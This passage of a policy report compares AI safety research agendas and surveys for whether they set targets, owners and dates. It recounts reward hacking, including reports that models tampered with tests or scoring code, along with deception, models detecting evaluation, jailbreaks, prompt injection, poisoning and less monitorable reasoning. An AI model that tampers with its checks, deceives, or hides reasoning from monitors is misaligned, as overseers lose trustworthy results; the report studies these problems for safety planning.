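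A second list, organized by policy area, is more practical. It groups about 35 research directions that "experts judge most urgent" under seven headings: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. Nearly all the directions have section numbers. An official who works on child safety can find the relevant research in half a page, from filters that keep abuse material out of training data to studies of how often the harms occur. The list is less helpful to an official dividing money between child safety and cyber misuse, because it ranks neither the seven areas nor the items within them.

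There is a hint of a ranking in the section numbers cited by the policy list and by a short note on themes common to all the areas. Together, the list and note cite 16 of the main report's 21 lowest-level topics. Of the five left out, infrastructure for agents is probably missing because of a wrong section number. The other four are honesty, cooperation between agents, mathematical guarantees of safety, and research into how models work internally and why they behave as they do.

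Perhaps these didn't fit a policy area. But the writers seem to have become less enthusiastic about one of them, research into a model's inner workings. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that it would "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". The 2026 edition describes it as unclear "if and how much unique, practical value" such techniques offer. If the contributors now think this work should get less new funding than tests of hacking ability, funders would want to know, but they have to infer it from cross-references.

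The Singapore Consensus also partly orders problems by dependence, though only in scattered remarks. Models can now often tell when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. Decisions about releasing a model rest on those results, so that problem has to come early. Companies also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and the 2026 edition calls the fact that nobody has verified the supervisors "a core research gap". A careful reader could turn these remarks into a diagram of what depends on what, but the document does not include one.

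There is little to assess on resources. Bengio and colleagues state that AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, and that spending on capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. They give no figure for current or required safety spending, and don't refer readers to a separate implementation plan. Identifying the areas that need more investment would require at least a rough account of who spends what on each. The nearest thing in the report is a remark that research on AI's wider effects on society is "greatly under-emphasized".

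### What changed in fourteen months

The second edition is the first real chance to see whether anyone is tracking progress. Only about three dozen people contributed to both editions, so some differences between them may simply reflect the change in contributors.

| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | One paragraph at the end of the control part | One of the four main parts |
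| Metrology, the science of measurement | A section of its own | No section |
| Open-weight models | Discussed under robustness | A section of its own |
| AI agents | Scattered passages | Three sections and the companion report |
| AI companies' internal use of their own models | Not a topic | A new entry on monitoring |
| Models' written reasoning | Under interpretability | Under control |
| Corrigibility, or making AI accept correction and shutdown | An entry under control | No entry, though the companion report covers stopping agents |
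| "Model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw for testing safety methods | A section of its own | No section |
| Targeted model editing | A section of its own | No section, though the introduction to its part still mentions it |

The Singapore Consensus explains most of the additions. It made resilience a separate part because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. It gave agents more space because businesses had started using them widely.

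The later version doesn't explain the removals. In 2025, Song and colleagues stressed the importance of research on model organisms and cited a survey that found too little of it. A year later, that section was gone. The shortage may have ended, the approach may have disappointed people, or an editor may have needed the space. By contrast, the chip industry gave a reason when it cut its clock-speed forecast.

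The loss of metrology is odder. The 2025 edition said that methods for assessing AI risk "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision", and made better measurement one of the three aims of risk assessment. The IMDA officials repeated that aim in their article for the OECD. The 2026 edition describes risk assessment in nearly the same sentence but omits the clause on metrology. It still calls for benchmarks that are easier to reproduce and closer to real use, so some of the concern remains. But the field needs repeatable measurements before it can set targets, and the passage on metrology was the Consensus's most direct statement of that need.

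The 2026 edition adds a box at the start of each of its 21 topics, with the headings "Updates", "Advantages" and "Challenges". The updates describe the state of the field, and none of them reports what became of a 2025 priority. Some contain news, such as that leading models now make fewer false statements. Others could have been written in any year, like the one on monitoring the wider use of AI: "Ongoing research progress is being made". Only one of the 21 updates includes a figure, the 60,000 successful attacks, and there is no earlier count to compare it with.

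A longer summary at the start of each part lists developments since the first meeting and the research needed in response. Most of these developments are new dangers, such as models that can help with biological weapons or chatbots involved in users' suicides. This is a useful form of tracking, since a plan should change when needs change. But the summaries cover what went wrong after April 2025 in much more detail than what the research achieved.

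#### Jailbreaks

In 2025 the entry on training models to withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks ended: "Developing and implementing more effective robustness training techniques remains a key challenge." The 2026 version of that sentence drops the words "Developing and".

The text around that sentence did change. The first edition's "principal technique" for resisting deliberate attacks was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. The second edition calls the same technique "a standard but flawed defense". The 2026 entry also cites AISI, the UK's testing institute, as evidence that developers have made their safeguards much harder to break, though attackers who try hard enough still succeed every time.

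This is progress, and it is the sort that people can measure. If the entry had given the hours an expert attacker needed in 2025 and in 2026, one line would have told funders how fast defences were improving, and the next edition could have added a third number. As it stands, the reader learns that the effort has "greatly" increased. (Both editions do give a figure for a related problem, how much retraining it takes to undo the safeguards on an open-weight model.)

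#### Access for outside testers

Outside testers need to examine a model closely, and developers worry that it will be copied or stolen. Ideally, testers couldn't access the model's internal parameters, and developers couldn't see exactly which tests were run. In 2025 Song and colleagues named two open challenges: deciding how much access each kind of test requires, and engineering a secure system. The 2026 edition lists the same two in almost the same words.

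Its box adds that academics now firmly agree that deeper access improves scrutiny. It also reports an "implementation gap" between the secure systems that are possible and those that companies have put in place. Since researchers already agree on the value of deeper access, progress on this entry may depend less on another year of research than on a company willing to install such a system.

### When the method already exists

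The 2026 edition makes that point much more broadly, stating in its executive summary that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods". If that is right, the problem in those cases was a lack of adoption rather than a lack of research.

The strength of the claim varies within the Singapore Consensus. In the part on development, "many" incidents become "some", and they were only "likely" preventable with familiar techniques such as fine-tuning, monitoring and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults). The conclusion is blunter, stating that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives were not enough to make companies act. The Singapore Consensus doesn't list or count the incidents, so nobody can check whether "many" or "some" is more accurate.

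The Singapore Consensus does supply good evidence on one kind of harm, "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse such requests, but some other commercial providers lacked effective safeguards. A company can't plausibly blame the state of the science for failing to block something its competitors already block. Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content are in a similar position. The Singapore Consensus says the methods need more work, but that the largest barrier is getting companies to agree on standards and build them into products.

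Better research would still make a direct difference on other problems. No developer has a safeguard that reliably withstands determined jailbreaking. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily switch off its external filters, and methods for removing dangerous knowledge from the model itself aren't yet robust.

The chip industry counted a technology as having arrived only once companies had it in production. A comparable milestone for nudification would be the date by which every major image generator refuses such requests. Meeting it would require no discovery, but it would take pressure from regulators, customers or courts. The Singapore Consensus identifies adoption as a bottleneck but can do little about it, because it leaves policy research out of its scope. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability, and it proposes research into why companies fail to apply the safeguards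 they already have.

### Where rivals might share the work

The passages marked "areas of mutual interest" may be the most promising material for a plan. They identify work that competing companies or countries could share with little disadvantage to themselves. Both editions compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information.

One example is the filters that developers use to keep instructions for biological weapons out of training data. These filters are easy to share, and no company gains from having that material in its model. Risk thresholds are another example, and a third is technology built into AI chips that can prove what is running on them. Governments could use it to check that others were keeping an agreement without seeing their trade secrets. But Song and colleagues point out that techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out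 of a model may be too sensitive to share.

The chip companies made a similar division when they shared dates and requirements but kept their manufacturing methods private. The Singapore Consensus outlines what would be shared but doesn't specify which companies would take part or what each would hand over. Its contributors may also have become a little less confident. In 2025 they described these as things that developers would find it "in their self-interest to share widely", but in 2026 they described them as things with "minimal downside risks in collaborating on".

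Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has since taken up one of these areas, incident reporting. Both editions recommend that companies and countries report serious AI incidents to one another, as the aircraft industry does with accidents, and the 2026 edition lists shared reporting among the themes common to all seven policy areas. On 28 October 2026, Wong proposed an international pilot of incident reporting at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company.

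The idea of pooling incident reports is older than the Consensus, so the scientists deserve only part of the credit. But the Singapore government, which hosted them, has now chosen this item from the document and publicly endorsed it. A pilot would need members, a start date and rules for what counts as a serious incident, and outsiders could then see which companies and countries had joined.

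## Open-problem surveys, 2015 to 2026

The Singapore contributors built their first draft partly from surveys of open problems, which AI safety researchers had by then been writing for ten years. None of the six main surveys from 2015 to 2025 gives dated targets or says who would meet them. But some propose experiments, and one explains which advances depend on which others.

Five of the six surveys appeared before 2025. Their descriptions of what AI can do are badly out of date, but enough time has passed to see what became of the problems they listed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is the closest thing to an updated survey of those problems.

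### How the authors chose their problems

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with input from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and *AI Magazine* first published it in 2015. Its 17 topics range from forecasting which jobs machines will take over to the law on autonomous weapons. The technical topics fall under four headings: verification, validity, security and control. Russell and his coauthors sum up control as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" They warn repeatedly that their topics are examples, not a complete list.

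Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) were choosier. For *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* they wanted problems on which people could start experiments immediately, and they deliberately avoided arguing about superintelligent machines. They settled on five, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
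- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: the robot can't ask a person about every stray object, but it has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its job on a factory floor and brings the same harsh chemicals into an office.

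In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues chose machine learning (ML) problems that more capable systems would make worse, or that looked likely to get harder during the 2020s. Their four areas are robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes using ML to defend against cyberattacks. Unlike the Singapore contributors, who never promised a roadmap, they introduce their list as "a new roadmap for ML Safety".

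By 2024 the surveys had dozens of authors. Forty-two people wrote *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), which lists 18 challenges, 13 of them purely technical, and 214 numbered research questions. They included only challenges they considered undisputed, ready for research and relevant to current or forthcoming models, and left more speculative dangers to other papers.

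In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues survey the tools that regulators would need, such as a way to check where a chip is or what data went into a model. They arrange 38 problem areas in a grid. The rows are six things that people governing AI need to be able to do, such as verifying a developer's claims, and the columns are data, computing power, models and deployment. The grid is good for finding gaps, but it gives no reason to fund one cell before another. The researchers take no position on whether governments should use the tools, and they point out that some of the aims conflict, since giving outsiders broad access to a system can make it less secure.

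Apollo Research compiled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, from the views of 29 authors. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a model's outputs.

| Survey | Authors | Problems | Basis of selection | Measures and experiments | Order | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
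| Russell and colleagues | 3 | 17 topics | Input from a conference | None worked out | Short-term and long-term | None |
| Amodei and colleagues | 6 | 5 problems | Ready for experiments | Experiments for every problem, no target scores | Only within each set of experiments | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 4 | 4 areas | Likely to get worse as AI improves | Ideas for tests, no target scores | No, all four needed | None |
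| Anwar and colleagues | 42 | 18 challenges, 214 questions | Undisputed and ready for research | Questions, including how to measure safety | No | None |
| Reuel and colleagues | 33 | 38 areas | A grid of needs and targets | Example questions | No, sorted by reader's expertise | None |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 29 | Three groups, unnumbered | Authors' combined views | Existing measures and their faults | Partly, by dependence | None |

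### What a planner could use

Amodei and colleagues came closest to writing milestones. To study oversight, they suggested starting with a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the learning system its reward in only a random 10% of attempts. If it learned nearly as quickly as a system that sees every reward, researchers would move on to Atari games and then to real tasks, such as controlling a walking robot. The proposal has a measure and a sequence of steps, and lacks only a deadline, someone responsible for the work and a definition of "nearly".

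Hendrycks and colleagues also had sensible ideas about measurement. For instance, they suggested judging an automated cyberattack warning by how early it comes, how often it is right, how many attacks it misses and how well it is explained. But they didn't say how early or accurate a warning should be, so no result could show that a system was good enough.

Sharkey and colleagues did best at putting the problems in order. To reverse-engineer a model, researchers split it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. The first step is already difficult, because single artificial neurons, the obvious parts, each respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues then discuss how much of this process each practical use would require. An alarm for when a model acts for abnormal reasons mainly needs better ways of splitting the model up, not deep descriptions of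 the parts. A test for signs of deception is probably feasible already, since even a shallow description could flag something worth investigating. A formal guarantee might require understanding the model across every task it can do.

A funder can therefore work backwards from a use to the research it depends on, much as Garcia and Bray's planners worked back from a car's fuel economy to its engine computer. Sharkey and colleagues also suggest that their field concentrate on auditing models, debugging them and monitoring them in use. They argue that many other researchers already work on steering what models do, but hardly anyone outside their field studies how models arrive at it.

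The surveys also describe problems with how the field measures success. Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a "circuit", a small set of connected parts that seems to produce it, and then score how faithfully the circuit reproduces what the whole model does. The scores depend on details of the testing method, and a circuit that works on average can fail on individual examples. Most published successes also involve tasks that researchers chose for their simplicity. A target such as "explain 90% of the model" would be meaningless until researchers fixed these problems.

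None of the surveys gives a budget, but Anwar and colleagues meant each of their questions to be roughly the size of a doctoral dissertation, and they add that many could take far more work. At four years per dissertation, their 214 questions would take about 850 years of work. Some aren't really dissertation topics, however. Question 211, for example, is about who owns the data that a language model creates, which courts and legislatures will have to settle.

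### Reward hacking

Russell and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with a robot vacuum told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. They expected machines to take control of their own rewards only in the long term, once systems had become very capable.

Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could start on the problem at once. They already had real examples, such as an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up a nearby computer's signal. One of the six causes they listed is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people or machines aim for it. If a robot's reward depends on how much bleach it uses, for example, it may pour the bleach down the drain. They also listed ten possible remedies, including "trip wires", flaws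 that designers plant to catch an agent exploiting them. They warned that a capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues called reward hacking "proxy gaming". By then an agent in a boat-racing game had learned to score points while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. They also raised a newer concern, that a system rewarded for human approval can gain by deceiving the human. In 2024 Anwar and colleagues listed reward hacking, deception and power-seeking as dangers of agents built on language models.

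It has since appeared in leading commercial models. In June 2025 METR, which tests advanced AI, reported that some had tampered with the tests or the scoring code to get higher marks. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025), by the head of the research organisation FAR.AI, listed deception among the concrete harms that became more visible that year.

Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They were right, but they gave no dates or numbers, so nobody can tell whether the increase came early or how much research since then has limited it.

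### Tasks too hard for people to check

In 2016 the main obstacle to oversight was the time it took. Amodei and colleagues imagined rewarding a cleaning robot according to how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. The user could make that judgement, but not thousands of times. Among other solutions, they proposed training a second model to predict the reward from a small number of examples.

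In 2017 a team that included Christiano and Amodei, two of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," successfully trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. AI companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into helpful chatbots, so this may be the most valuable idea in any of the six surveys.

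Its success exposed a harder problem. The method needs people who can tell which of two answers is better, and they often can't when a model writes a long proof or a large program, however many hours they have. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this and proposed systems that would verify statements too difficult for people to check in a reasonable time, and scrutinize claims that are convincing but false. Anwar and colleagues gave the oversight of agents its own heading.

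The unverified AI supervisors that companies now use raise the same difficulty. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was concerned with how rarely a person could check a robot's work, and assumed the person would judge it correctly.

### Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues treated robustness as a problem of accidents. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings will do badly in a noisy room, and will often assign high confidence to its mistakes. They wanted a system that usually performs well on unfamiliar data and detects when it doesn't. They listed deliberate attacks separately, under related subjects.

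"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and then testing it on noisy and accented speech. The recogniser could make mistakes, but its confidence had to match its accuracy. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio and handles accents and background noise far better than earlier systems. That doesn't quite meet the challenge, because a system can make fewer mistakes and still be too confident when it makes them.

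Hendrycks and colleagues grouped rare events and hostile attacks under one heading. They also criticized researchers for concentrating on a simplified problem in which an attacker may change an image only very slightly. This restriction is easy to write in mathematics and makes results easy to compare, but real attackers don't obey it. Someone writing a malicious program only has to get it past the detector and doesn't care whether it resembles a harmless one. The criticism is a useful warning for anyone setting targets in this field, because a convenient measure can lead researchers to work for years on a problem that attackers don't pose.

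Chatbots let attackers use ordinary language. Anwar and colleagues devote one of their 18 challenges to jailbreaks and to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Another covers poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Defences have improved, but not enough to stop determined attackers, and the range of attacks has grown from slightly altered images to anything a person can type.

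### Who keeps score

These histories show that it's risky to judge the field by its headings, which can stay the same while researchers make progress. Oversight, robustness and reward hacking were all on the list in 2016 and are still unsolved. But researchers solved much of the original oversight problem before meeting a harder one. Robustness improved, though the term also came to cover more. Reward hacking is the most discouraging of the three, because better systems find more loopholes.

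Problems also drop off the lists, and that's just as hard to interpret. Side effects and safe exploration were two of the five problems in 2016. In 2021 side effects became part of a broader discussion of unintended consequences, and safe exploration no longer had a heading. Neither is among the 18 challenges of 2024, although Anwar and colleagues mention side effects as a possible result of giving an agent vague instructions. Language models may have made side effects such as a broken vase easier to avoid, because they are trained on a lot of text about what people don't want broken. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a post on the research discussion site Alignment Forum, argues that certain older concerns don't apply to language models. Anwar and colleagues expected better performance to solve or sidestep some of their challenges.

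Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman had worked on both the 2016 list and its 2021 successor, so they were well placed to settle such questions. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) drew on "five years of hindsight" to offer a revised and expanded collection focused on what remained unsolved. Steinhardt, Schulman and their co-authors must have formed a view of what had worked, but the paper didn't report on each of the five old problems.

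Other authors compare the scope of earlier lists instead of their results. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger set out how their research directions differ from those of 2015 and 2016. Anwar and colleagues explain that earlier lists were narrower or didn't focus on language models. These comparisons justify writing a new survey, but a funder can't learn from them what the earlier lists achieved.

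A few documents partly assess progress. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) revisits the problem of side effects and reports that one technique, inverse reward design, avoids them "to some degree". The technique treats the stated reward as an incomplete guide to what the designer wanted. The post *How hard a problem is alignment* offers a "guesstimate" that alignment is perhaps 10% to 20% done. Because this figure covers the whole field, it can't show which research worked.

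A better record would not take long to write. The 2021 survey could have included a page on the experiments that Amodei and colleagues had proposed five years earlier, listing who had tried each one, what happened and whether it was still worth doing. The next survey could do the same for the 214 questions from 2024. Stephen Casper would be a good candidate to write it, since he contributed to all three of the surveys from 2024 and 2025 and was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

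### The case for lists without dates

Surveys also serve purposes that don't need a schedule, above all recruiting people. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the research priorities of 2015. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark heads, published the letter and then funded research, including some of Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a better list. The 2015 list had no budget, but it helped bring in this money within about a year.

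*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave new researchers specific problems to work on. For side effects, it proposed a toy world in which an agent moves a block around many vases without being told to avoid them. Other researchers soon built AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds, including one where the agent has to reach a goal without doing anything irreversible. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which cites both, tries rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible. A clear description of the problem and an easy way to start were enough to prompt this work without anyone assigning it.

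It is harder to judge how much credit the list deserves. The passage on learning from occasional rewards draws heavily on an essay Christiano had already written, and he and Amodei then helped carry out the research, which they would probably have done without the list. The list was more useful to people outside that circle, who could now see what the problem was and why it mattered. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for such readers, and say they want to help junior researchers and newcomers find a topic.

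The most famous precedent is the list of 23 mathematical problems that David Hilbert drew up in 1900. It had no deadlines, no budget and nobody in charge, yet mathematicians worked on the problems for the rest of the century. Max Dehn, a student of Hilbert's, solved the third almost at once by proving that you can't always cut up one flat-sided solid and reassemble it into another of the same volume. The tenth was to find a general method of telling whether an equation of a certain kind has whole-number solutions. It stayed open until 1970, when Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists.

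Hilbert's list could do without milestones because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. This also lets them review progress, as the American Mathematical Society did at a 1974 symposium on the problems. The tenth problem took 70 years to solve, but the delay harmed no one. Safety researchers have no such agreement on what counts as a solution, and delay is riskier for them because AI systems become more capable in the meantime. Most of their problems are closer to Hilbert's sixth, which asked for the axioms of physics and was so broad that people still disagree about how much of it has been solved.

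A few of the surveys' questions are as sharp as Hilbert's. Anwar and colleagues ask whether the right prompt could get a fixed model to do anything at all. If so, no amount of safety training could make it proof against jailbreaks. They cite a proof that such a model can exist and need not be very large. But the proof relies on hand-picked internal settings and impractically long prompts, and nobody knew whether ordinary training could produce such a model. With an answer, developers would know whether to keep trying to make the model itself unbreakable or to spend the money on safeguards around it.

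## Agendas and programmes run by one organisation

Research plans written by a single organisation are mostly better than consensus reports and surveys at specifying owners and resources, but they still rarely set dates. OpenAI's Superalignment project, the best-known plan with a date, also had named leaders and a promise of a fifth of the company's computing power, but it lasted less than a year.

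### The UK institute's agenda

AISI released its research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The trade press again called it a roadmap, in the UKAuthority headline *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* divides the work into eleven areas, most of which have their own team. Six cover particular risks, such as hacking, other crime, and AI systems that act without human oversight. Two cover better ways of measuring what models can do. The last three cover solutions: safeguards against misuse, alignment, and control, meaning restrictions and monitoring that should work even if a model isn't trustworthy. For nearly every area, AISI describes a problem and its methods, and lists its objectives.

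AISI's objectives have no dates or budgets. A few are specific products, such as a software package for calculating how uncertain a test result is, but many begin with "understand". AISI also keeps some of its methods and objectives secret because they are sensitive. That is reasonable for a body that works with national security agencies, but it means outsiders can't tell whether AISI has no target or is keeping it secret.

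AISI's work on crime suggests another reason to avoid targets. With other parts of government, it wrote requests for criminal help, such as how to embezzle money without alerting the auditors. It sends these to various models, and another model grades each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or substantial help. The share of substantially helpful replies would make a good target, but AISI doesn't train the models, so it can only tell developers what it found and hope they act on it.

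### Turning a safety case into jobs

AISI's alignment team has a good method for deciding what outsiders should work on. The team starts from a claim it hopes to defend eventually, that an AI system is honest even when it is more capable than the people checking it. The team chose honesty because a deceptive system could hide other safety problems, and because researchers could use an honest system to help with the remaining work.

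Next, the team sketches the safety case and looks for missing evidence. Its first sketch, from 2025, relies on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. The team hopes that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent. The safety case depends on four claims, and each has a gap that researchers could work on.

| Claim | What could go wrong | Research that would help |
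|---|---|---|
| Training has made the system good at debate | Training ended before the system had tried the best strategies | Learning theory and interpretability |
| A good debater is mostly honest | A liar can build an argument too tangled to refute | Complexity theory, and studies of how judges go wrong |
| The system stays honest after release | It meets situations unlike those in training | Methods for continuing to train it in use |
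| Its users can tolerate occasional errors | One dishonest answer does serious damage | Methods that don't depend on average behaviour |

The second gap is a precise mathematical problem that a complexity theorist can work on without knowing much about chatbots. A dishonest debater can produce a tangled argument fairly quickly, while an honest opponent might need exponential time to find the flaw. If each extra step doubled the opponent's work, 30 extra steps would multiply it by about a billion.

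The team also uses what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that if a process such as training has converged, the resulting system must have some property. Theorists can work on the proof while experimenters find out whether real training converges.

Another problem is finding the inputs that would make a model behave maliciously. Interpretability researchers can attempt this without explaining every part of the model, and debate researchers can assume for now that somebody will solve it, so neither group has to wait for the other.

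Like the chip industry's linked tables, this shows what depends on what, and it is better worked out than anything in the Singapore reports. It still lacks quantities and dates. For instance, AISI doesn't specify how often a debater may lie before the second claim fails. Several of these problems would also lose much of their purpose if debate turned out not to work. AISI expects to widen its research as other approaches become promising.

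AISI has since set up a fund for outside researchers. The government first advertised it at £15 million in a grant notice called *The Alignment Project*. The fund is now over £27 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and its backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and the Canadian and Australian institutes. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of it, according to a government announcement that Granted AI reposted. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI also offers computing power and help from its own researchers.

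Griffin (2026), writing for a grants website, reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries and that AISI made 60 awards in the first round. If those 60 shared the whole fund equally, each would get about £450,000, enough for a few researchers for two or three years. Each award pays a team to work on a stated problem, so the agenda and the fund together pass the tests of ownership and resources.

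AISI's progress tracking is weaker. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), covers "the year's biggest achievements", which leaves little room for objectives that slipped. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduces AISI's report on two years of testing. That report tracks AI systems rather than AISI's research, but it includes the kind of number that the Singapore entry on jailbreaks lacks. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 40 times as long to break the later one's safeguards against biological misuse.

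### ARIA changes its mind

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government, wrote a plan much closer to a roadmap and then cancelled part of it. *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original aim was a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only after a mathematical proof that the risk stayed below an agreed limit.

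ARIA split the work into technical areas. The first would build tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs. The second, TA2, would train AI to use those tools, and the third would try the results on practical problems such as running electricity networks.

The second phase of TA2 was to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, applicants would propose technical milestones, ARIA and the winning team would agree on them at the start, and the team would report on progress and costs every quarter. ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget. As written, the plan had every element of a roadmap except published progress reports.

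ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published that month (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director said a dedicated team had become less valuable because companies would probably soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, a view based on a trend across the last four or five leading models. By then it seemed more likely than not that no applicant would win. When the director mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping at once.

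The £18 million went to the first technical area, for more ambitious tools and faster delivery. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives a second reason for the new direction: governments had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. ARIA therefore put more emphasis on making society resilient to AI's harms.

ARIA handled the cancellation well, although it must have annoyed anyone who had spent weeks on an application. It explained what had changed and where the money went, which gives readers enough information to disagree with the decision. They might doubt, for example, that commercial models will be good at the particular mathematics ARIA needs. The milestones had little to do with the decision, however. ARIA changed course before there was a winning team to report on progress, and quarterly reports wouldn't have revealed that governments were losing interest in gatekeepers.

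### Other governments

The UK seems to be unusual in publishing plans like these. None of the equivalent bodies in the US, Japan, South Korea and China appears to have issued a research agenda in 2026 with targets, owners and dates. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, with a list of duties such as testing models for national security risks. Japan's institute has mainly published guides to evaluating AI. South Korea's opened in late 2024 inside a state-funded electronics laboratory, and China's is a network of existing institutions.

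Canada has joined the British programme instead. Amii (2026), an AI research centre in Alberta, announced that the Canadian institute's research programme was funding four Canadian researchers under the Alignment Project, two of them Amii fellows. Smaller countries may find joining another country's programme more useful than writing their own agenda.

### Google DeepMind's readiness plan

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the most skilled 1% of adults at a wide range of mental tasks, and thought it plausible that developers would build one by 2030.

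DeepMind sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harm from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault), and concentrates on the first two. To prevent misuse, it would test whether a model has a dangerous ability and, if so, restrict who can use it, watch for abuse and protect the model from theft. To address misalignment, it would train the model well, with AI helping people to judge the model's work, and limit the damage if that training fails.

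The paper has no schedule or budget. It sets no dates because it was unclear when AGI would arrive, and a milestone for 2029 is useless if the danger arrives in 2028. Instead, it aims for an "anytime" approach, built from methods that developers could quickly add to their existing ways of training and running models. It also assumes that AI will improve without sudden leaps, so that each method can be tried on weaker systems first.

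Readiness is a serious alternative to a roadmap, but it can have targets too. DeepMind could state how many weeks it would need to install each defence on its best model. It could also run a drill every year and publish the result.

### Anthropic's list and two changes of direction

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from January 2025, lists work that the company's alignment researchers would like to see done outside the company, on subjects such as evaluating alignment, overseeing systems that outperform people, and resisting jailbreaks. Some of the advice is specific. For example, the researchers want jailbreak tests to measure whether an attacker obtained seriously harmful help, because getting a model to be rude is a much smaller failure. But nobody in particular has to do any of the work, so the list has the same gaps as a survey, even though one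 company wrote it.

Research teams inside the companies can commit more easily, and two have recently explained a change of plan. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been trying to reverse-engineer models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved to problems that it could help solve directly and where it had a comparative advantage. The team would use experiments to measure its progress.

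Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It too had long aimed to reverse-engineer models completely, but it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

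Lindsey's reasons are mostly recent events. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. People who check models by reading what they write may therefore miss more. Several models had also attacked real computer systems, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" during the attacks.

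Sharkey and colleagues had already pointed out that monitoring can work with less complete explanations than a formal guarantee needs, so both teams have moved towards less scientifically demanding uses. Lindsey's window also lets readers check, by June 2028, which of this research Anthropic's safety staff are using. The window isn't a milestone, because Lindsey doesn't name a result that the team must reach by then.

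### Superalignment

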